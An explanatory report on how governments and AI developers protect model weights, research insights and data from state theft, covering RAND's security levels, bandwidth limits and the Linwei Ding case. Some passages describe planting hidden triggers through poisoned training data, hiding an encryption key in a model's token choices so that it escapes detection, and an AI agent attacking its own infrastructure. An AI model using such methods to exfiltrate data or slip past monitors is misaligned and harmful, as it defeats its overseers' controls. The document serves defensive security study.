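# How states protect AI models and data as national security assets

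## What states are protecting, and from what

Several governments now treat the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the data that go into them and the people who build them as national security assets, meaning things that a rival state might steal, copy, corrupt or cut off. Private companies own most of these models and data, so a government that wants to protect a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) usually has to protect a company's product. The best-known owners are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and Moonshot in China.

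### What goes into a model, and what a thief can take

Developers build a model from computing power, data and algorithms, the three inputs that *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) describes for lawyers. A language model begins as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. To train it, developers use thousands of specialised chips to run text through the model, predict each next word fragment, and adjust the numbers slightly when a prediction is wrong. After trillions of predictions the numbers encode much of what the text contained. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers.

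A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion weights, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Most customers never receive the weights and instead have API access, which means they send questions over the internet and the company's computers return answers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

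Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model could produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) for less than half a cent. Those figures are old, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research investment behind model weights in the billions of dollars. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the copy for other purposes. A thief can copy weights like any other file, although they can run to terabytes, which gives defenders some chance of noticing the transfer. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, described spending almost half the job on "protecting that one file" in an early interview (VentureBeat,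 *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). Developers cannot recall a leaked copy. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked permanently, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to build. An insight can take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, or only a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to defend in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen insight can't be run straight away, but a thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can apply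 it to every later model. The gain can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

Training data are easy to copy but often not very secret, because developers scrape much of the material from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A thief gains most from the rest, such as carefully cleaned collections and government or company records that were already sensitive before training.

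User records are also worth stealing. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, describes people who keep verbatim records of all their conversations for an AI system to draw on, including things they would otherwise tell only a therapist or a spouse. A foreign intelligence service could use these records to coerce them. Companies take a similar risk when they write down their working knowledge for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Stolen designs for an advanced chip-making machine are not enough to keep one running, because that also takes the experience of teams of engineers. Lohn worries that more and more of this experience will be stored in files, which could be stolen too.

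### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists distinguish three properties of anything they protect, each subject to a different threat. The same division applies fairly well to AI.

| Property | Meaning | Threat | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read or copy the asset | Theft and copying | A spy takes the weights, or a competitor trains a model on another model's answers |
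| Integrity | Nobody has altered the asset without permission | Manipulation | An attacker plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves |
| Availability | Those entitled to use the asset can do so when they need it | Loss of access | A supplier, or the supplier's government, switches off a model that foreign users depend on |

In September 2026 three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The targets were the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation works through a model's answers, so it does not require a break-in, and better security for the weights would not stop it.

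Manipulation can begin before a model exists. Lohn cited research in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. Lohn also cited a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. The test alone does not show whether anyone made the model do this on purpose.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the clearest loss of access so far. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid having to sort them by nationality. The restrictions did not last, as Chan notes, but allied users had learned that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

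These properties can conflict. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up confidentiality, but its users gain availability because no government can withdraw a file they have already downloaded. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers preserves confidentiality, but a government can cut off its users' access. Advice for protecting one property may therefore be poor advice for another. The two RAND reports deal with theft and mostly leave out manipulation and loss of access.

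### Security of AI and security against AI

People use "AI security" to mean both protecting AI systems from cyberattack and AI's consequences for national security, and Gekker and colleagues want the field to clear up this confusion. Two tasks need separate names. Security of AI means protecting a system and its parts from theft and sabotage, while security against AI means protecting everyone else from what the system, or a person using it, can do.

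A model that finds software flaws falls under both. Defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, while attackers can use it to break into other people's. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was new, and he gave two reasons why it was also worth stealing. Outsiders could not try it, so a Chinese agency would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Companies with such tools also held a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws. The first reason probably weakened on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The backlog is dangerous regardless of who can use the model, because attackers would need little more work to turn a list of unrepaired flaws into break-in tools.

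If a rival stole such a model, everyone whose software it can break would immediately be in danger. This is why states combine protecting AI models with defending against attacks that use them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, frames AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

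Theft and misuse still call for different remedies. In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets by combining Anthropic's commercially available models with its own software. The group didn't need to steal model weights, so securing them better would not have helped, but closer checks on customers might have. Gekker and colleagues add the case of an AI agent that attacks the infrastructure it runs on, which doesn't fit neatly into either category.

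### How a commercial product became a security asset

The Congressional Research Service compares frontier models to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and aircraft electronics, which governments have long controlled. According to Massey, American officials worry that models could be used for intelligence work, influence campaigns, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and military operations. A general-purpose model's harmless and harmful abilities are stored in the same weights. Developers can add safeguards, but someone who steals the weights can try to remove them.

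A second reason for protecting models is that copying one costs less than training it. This makes theft attractive to any state that is behind and a public concern in the country that is ahead. Lohn argued that before Americans give AI companies energy, water, financial backing and relief from regulation, Congress should demand assurance that the companies can protect what they build.

The rivalry between the United States and China is less symmetrical than the word "race" implies. In Lohn's account, American companies are trying to build the most capable system at almost any cost, while Chinese companies aim for wide use by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes but have tended to trail American ones by about half a year. China's motives for theft are also mixed. Its government blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 its companies had bought none of the AI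 chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders fear relying on technology that a foreign power could cut off in a crisis.

China increasingly has technology of its own to guard. In September 2026 it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, analysts defended the draft export catalogue of October 2026 by arguing that China, which once relied on imported technology, now exports it too and has core technologies to keep in the country.

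### Securitisation and its critics

Scholars use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. In the theory that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in 1998, a political actor persuades an audience that the survival of something it values is under threat, and the audience then tolerates measures it would normally resist. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI, gives lockdowns during COVID-19, detention without trial and the Vietnam war as examples. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that successful securitisation means only that the portrayal persuaded people, whether or not the danger is real.

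The case for applying security measures to AI rests on the threat from state intelligence services, which Gekker and colleagues argue is more than any single company can handle. They add that governments have classified warnings and money for defences that no company could justify commercially. They estimate that defences against the best-funded states would take at least five years and the help of national security agencies to build. Several of them work for firms that could profit from such a programme, and they disclose this conflict, but more recent evidence is consistent with their argument. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale, enough to stop criminals but not skilled state hackers.

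Critics object mainly to the consequences of treating AI as a security issue. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of survival, which creates a nearly irresistible argument against regulation. Companies have used that argument in Washington, but the directive of 12 June 2026 is evidence against the paper's claim, because the government invoked national security to restrict a company's product. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that describing AI as a contest between nations helps to cause that contest and crowds out the alternative of treating AI as a danger to all of humanity.

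RUSI's objection is more practical. Under the June measures, a small group decides who may use the strongest models, based on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot inspect or challenge. Excluded countries may turn to Chinese open-weight models, and a focus on frontier models may divert effort from basic defences such as proper login controls. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer ordinary risk management, with precautions inside normal regulation, to a search for adversaries. Their evidence is twenty-five American statements, all made before the events of 2026.

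Given this agreement, the main dispute is over who decides, by what published criteria, and whether anyone can appeal. Security measures are easiest to justify when they protect against theft, because the attackers are often states and the developer whose property is at risk bears most of the burden. Limits on access are harder to justify because foreign users who had no part in the decision bear much of the burden.

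### The states compared

Governments can use the same word and mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms cluster around "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In European Union texts the closest was "health", in American texts "robustness", and in Chinese texts "stability"; the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Word patterns are evidence of how officials write rather than of what agencies do, and the American sample includes an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Still, the result is a warning against assuming that these governments are all guarding the same thing:

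- The United States has the leading closed models to protect, together with the research knowledge behind them.
- China has large models of its own, some of them trained on sensitive national data, and a technology supply that foreign governments can interrupt.
- The European Union relies heavily on American companies, so it has continued access to protect as well as the computing infrastructure and open-source tools that it hopes to build.
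- The United Kingdom shares that dependence, and has a planned "fully sovereign" frontier model to protect, which a group of companies including BAE Systems announced in 2026.
- States without frontier developers have their national databases, their access to foreign models and regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

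## Theft of model weights

Most of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by a team led by Sella Nevo. It divides attackers into five classes and defences into five matching levels, so that a developer or an official can say which attackers a system should withstand.

### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, from the interviews and published cases. The team included a vector if it found a successful real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Outsiders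 can't check the last kind of evidence, but RAND relied on it for only a few advanced vectors.

The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. After several rounds of comments and workshops, RAND settled on scores roughly in the middle of the experts' estimates, discarding any estimates that known cases contradicted. It assumed that the target was an ordinary technology company with only basic protection and counted an attack as a success if it helped the thief advance towards the weights, so the scores do not give the chance of stealing the weights from a well-defended developer.

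The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. The table gives one vector and one real case from each, with RAND's scores for a criminal group or insider (OC3) and for a top-priority operation by a leading state (OC5).

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Unknown software flaws: spies used four of them against the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company | 4 | 5 |
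| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving employees: a hacker tricked Uber staff into giving access in 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Breaking authentication: the SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing security altogether (3) | Wrong settings: Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction: researchers recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access | 1 | 3 |
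| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching computers with no internet connection: 17 families of malware did this over 15 years through USB devices | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Entering the building: thieves posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromised equipment: the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines | 4 | 5 |
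| Human intelligence (5) | Recruiting an employee: Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for over a decade | 4 | 5 |

Many of the methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable with a hidden chip can give an attacker remote control of a computer. Even amateurs scored 3 for deceiving employees.

Other methods are realistic only for states. Nine vectors (eight according to RAND's text) score 1 for all three weaker classes and higher for at least one class of state operation. Two of them, placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants and defeating a building's electronic locks and cameras, score 1 for OC3 and 5 for OC5. States can also collect zero-days, software flaws that the vendor has not yet found. A Chinese law, for example, gives the government early notice of them. A second barrier may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can break through several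 barriers in a row.

The scores for states are the least certain, because the experts agreed much more about criminals than about intelligence services. Some scores are probably too low by now. RAND marked the scores for AI-specific attacks and for deceiving employees as liable to change quickly, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable.

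### The five security levels

RAND describes each numbered attacker class, or operational capacity (OC), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The security level (SL) with the same number is the set of defences that should stop attackers in that class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, records of access to sensitive files |
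| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers and never on laptops, well-managed encryption keys, break-in tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A few central copies, tools that let staff use the weights without reading them, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
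| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and infrastructure | Separate servers for the weights, a hardware limit on outgoing data, encryption during use, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation or sealed devices, armed guards, no one alone with the system, only highly trusted suppliers |

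Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Under SL3, a developer's own researchers can no longer open the weight file. They can send the model text and receive text, run their own code on a server that releases very little data, or work in an isolated room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run code on the restricted server, 50 to work in the room and 20 to copy the weights. Many popular research tools don't meet SL3 because they give full access to the weights. Some experts wanted only a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

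At SL4, RAND calls for critical protections to rely on hardware instead of software. One example is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, although it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. RAND also raises the number of independent barriers from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have enough zero-days to defeat several.

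SL5 allows two ways of storing the weights. A developer can keep them on a completely isolated network and transfer at most 50 gigabytes out of it each month, with approval from several people. Or it can put them in sealed, tamper-proof devices that run the model but have no function for releasing its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI. RAND is also more cautious about what SL5 would achieve than about SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

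### What a company cannot do alone

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can pay for guards, shielded rooms and isolated networks, but it has more difficulty judging people and suppliers. SL5 allows only software and hardware that the company has built itself or that an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, has recommended. It also includes counterintelligence support for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material. Even SL4 calls for a screening programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel, with help from counterintelligence agencies where possible.

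Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, examined how far private companies could go on their own. Their draft has five tiers of staff vetting, which they call the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances. They leave open whether this vetting is strong enough, and suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers if it isn't. They also point to Trusted Foundry, a US government programme for secure chip supply, which private companies can use only when they work on government contracts.

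However, governments could not simply apply their existing procedures to AI companies. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described US clearances as too slow for the industry and noted that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. Dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would also slow research unacceptably.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights take up far more space than the text it writes, which gives defenders an advantage. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

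This is the reasoning behind limits on outbound bandwidth. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if a data centre lets out only 10 gigabytes, a thief cannot take more than that, whatever the method of attack. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests limiting a year's output to 5 per cent of the size of the weights, which for this model is about 25 kilobits per second. The limit should be built into the hardware, for instance with a cable that cannot carry more, because an attacker who controls the software could remove a software limit.

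But a thief could make do with a smaller file. Models still work reasonably well with four bits per weight, which would shrink the file in this example to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of specialised parts, so RAND warns that even 25 per cent of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. The table applies both reductions.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the original file per year |
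|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| Four bits per weight | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 0.125 terabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers to set upload limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Its SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month looks generous for a model of this size, because a thief could extract the four-bit copy in ten months if the reviewers missed every transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats upload limits as one of the most effective defences. Its other proposals include making weights harder to compress and marking them so that investigators can recognise a stolen copy.

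RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical. Some thought they were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to it. Whether they are practical depends partly on the number of users. One megabit per second carries dozens of pages of text every second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of customers.

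Newer proposals try to get more use out of the same limit. In one design from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the strongest model only answers very short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area.

Bandwidth limits have no effect on theft that avoids the network. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so an insider or a burglar can carry the weights out. The higher security levels therefore also ban personal devices, require a second person in the room and protect the chips against tampering.

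The limits also don't protect small secrets, such as the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who controls the server could hide such a secret in the model's answers. A model usually chooses each token at random from several plausible ones, and an altered server could make those choices encode the secret. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks the answers for hidden messages. In its tests, the method held leakage to 0.5 per cent or less with few false alarms. It can't replace other defences, because it detects hidden messages but doesn't prevent them.

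*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops a test for leaks that can run after every answer without raising the risk of a false alarm over time. It quickly caught the cruder attacks on all four models studied, but some subtler attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 2-terabyte file of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500.

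### Where developers stand

According to Thiergart, no frontier developer had publicly stated its security level by May 2025. Thiergart informally estimated that most were finishing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3, a few of the most advanced had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own machines, even laptops, which falls short of SL2. Thiergart co-leads a project that promotes stronger security and may be inclined to stress the gaps. But the security reviews that the Financial Times reported in 2026 similarly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The methods differ too much to show whether security improved in between.

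Senior security staff at both companies contributed to the 2026 draft of the SL5 standard. Their involvement shows interest but commits neither company to anything. Developers could not yet buy all the hardware the draft calls for. The draft reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. It warns that new security features take years to develop, so developers must approach chip makers early.

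The losses at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted were leaks, and RAND named no case in which a foreign intelligence service had taken a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft had occurred. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen weights would also have good reason to keep its use of them secret.

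### Turning SL5 into a standard

RAND said it intended its levels as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or compliance regime. A developer that wants to reach SL5 needs more exact instructions, and some of the work takes years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029 of adopting SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders.

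Thiergart and colleagues published the group's first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. It is voluntary and supplements a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds. The draft covers only measures that need an early start, such as those involving buildings and chips.

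The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no outside connections, where staff and AI models do research. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits the size of data transfers out of an enclave, and anything larger must travel on encrypted disks. The buildings follow the rules for US intelligence facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances and no wireless devices.

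A model in such a network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they are considering a developer close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to customers. The cost would be much higher for a company that depends on subscriptions. The limit on transfers between buildings could also rule out training one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even encrypted long-distance links would be safe from the most capable states.

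Official work has also begun, but it is at an early stage. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 for a July workshop. On 27 July the agency released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with older scientific supercomputers to find gaps in their security, and it took comments until 25 September. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues for treating these sites as a separate class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. An SL3 standard may matter more in the near term, since the leading developers appear to be close to that level, while SL5 would require new buildings and probably new chips.

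### Can anyone keep a file in use from a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others believed SL3 would be enough against every attacker. Past failures give the first view some support. US intelligence agencies have themselves lost secret hacking tools, and one expert told RAND that classified networks, which should have no contact with the internet, made unintended connections about 300 times a year.

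A file can be used without anyone being able to read it, however. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, can keep their secret digital keys inside a device that uses them without ever releasing them. RAND's sealed device for weights follows this example. Someone who gained control of the device's inputs could still misuse the model without copying it. In a similar way, attackers who broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

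Delaying a theft reduces what a determined state gains, even if it eventually succeeds. If Chinese models trail American ones by the half-year that Lohn estimated, a Chinese thief who needed 185 days to copy a model would have roughly what China's own developers could offer by then. Slow copying also gives the defender more time to notice the theft and, if the model is good at finding software flaws, gives everyone else more time to repair those flaws. Delay helps less against a thief who stays hidden and steals each new model, or against a state with no strong developers of its own.

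Making theft harder forces states to choose their targets. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a developer that can stop OC4 operations is vulnerable to far fewer attacks. Budget figures are a less reliable guide to what will deter a state, because intelligence services reuse tools and access they have already paid for. One more theft may therefore cost them much less than the figures suggest.

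RAND's estimates mostly assume that the thief is a foreign government acting in secret. Developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services are willing to use state power against domestic companies.

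## Theft of research knowledge and controls on researchers

Limits on outgoing data protect model weights because the files are large, but they do not protect an idea that one engineer can explain to another in a minute.

Algorithmic insights usually exist in several forms. The same training method may be in a code repository, a design document, a slide for executives and its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore don't try to match defences to particular kinds of insight. A developer can keep weights only on servers, but researchers can't work on a method without reading about it, writing code for it and discussing it with colleagues.

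One example of valuable research knowledge is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who had obtained this technique before its publication in 2017 could have used it to make every later language model more useful. A thief without the chips or engineers to apply such a method could still sell it to someone who had them.

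Outsiders can work out some insights without stealing anything. Once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before it answers, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. Other insights, such as a subtle change to the training procedure, may leave no trace in the product, so a competitor would need inside information to copy them.

### What a stolen lead is worth

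Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given test score halved about every eight months, which gives a rough way to value a stolen lead. At that rate, a lead of *m* months in algorithms cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(*m*/8). A thief who closed a gap of six months would need 59 per cent as much computing power as before. Closing a gap of one year would cut this to 35 per cent, and two years to 12.5 per cent.

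Most thefts would be worth less than these figures, which assume that the thief obtains everything the leader learned in that time and can use all of it. The figures also leave out the growth in chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have roughly tripled what each unit of computing power can achieve each year. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly fifteenfold a year. A thief who stole a full year of algorithmic progress but gained no chips would get only the threefold improvement, which equals about five months of the leaders' combined progress.

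Research insights matter most to a country that is short of chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to better algorithms. DeepSeek's widely cited figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A thief who stole the insights would save much of the cost of that earlier research and part of the cost of the final run.

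A stolen insight also loses its value when others discover it or something better replaces it. Some insights stay valuable for only a few weeks, others for years.

### RAND's survey of the threat

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method of RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Twenty experts in AI research, hardware and security contributed to a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten separately in their own time. They judged which classes of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences would reduce the risk. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and compared the strength of attackers and defences to find where the proposed security levels were too weak or too strong.

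The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Most come from the earlier report, but six are new:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing out secrets in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

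The experts ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These methods include deceiving employees, learning secrets from former employees, and exploiting leaked passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. By contrast, only states can realistically plant an agent among a company's job applicants.

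Employees can also reveal secrets accidentally, in a conference talk or at a party. In a pending American case, by contrast, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. They persuaded a court to keep the engineer in custody by citing "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", but they have not yet proved the accusation.

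Research knowledge can also leak through AI tools. A coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase might reveal a restricted project to an employee without permission to see it.

The study relies on crude yes-or-no answers from only twenty experts, so it is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often each method succeeds.

### Five levels and the cost of secrecy

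RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are designed against the same five classes of attacker as its levels for model weights. Each insight level adds to the weight level of the same number. A company can still aim for different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

| Level | Examples of added measures | How the company divides its research | Effect on work |
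|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests | No special division | Minimal |
| ISL2 | No sensitive research over insecure channels; exit procedures for departing staff | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices; software that looks for unusual staff behaviour | Formal compartments with codewords and lists of authorised staff | Noticeable |
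| ISL4 | Soundproof and shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; staff must report relationships | Encryption separates the compartments | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
| ISL5 | Staff with government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; living quarters on site | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Security comes before convenience, even during a breakdown |

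The main defence is compartmentalisation, which divides research into compartments so that each employee sees only part of it. This limits the damage when other defences fail. A company may never identify a planted agent, but at ISL4 the agent should be able to reach only one compartment. The operating system enforces the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't open files in another.

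Compartments can slow research considerably because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. A specialist in training data may have the answer to a problem in model design, but at ISL5 the two teams might never discuss it. The experts agreed that insights need compartments, but they disagreed sharply about measures that reduce productivity. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified so much disruption. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

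### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google as a software engineer, stole documents about the company's AI supercomputers. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the systems that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They only partly fit RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which includes methods for running models more efficiently but excludes computing power itself. The same method of theft would have worked for almost any research document.

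According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking files on 21 May 2022. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files this way over the next year. In June 2022 he began receiving emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He later sent the company's chat group a document that cited experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

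Google had many of the usual defences. It logged file transfers, limited the documents to staff whose jobs involved them, and automatically restricted network access for employees travelling to China. It also looked for employees whose badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his request so that he would appear to be at the office in the United States.

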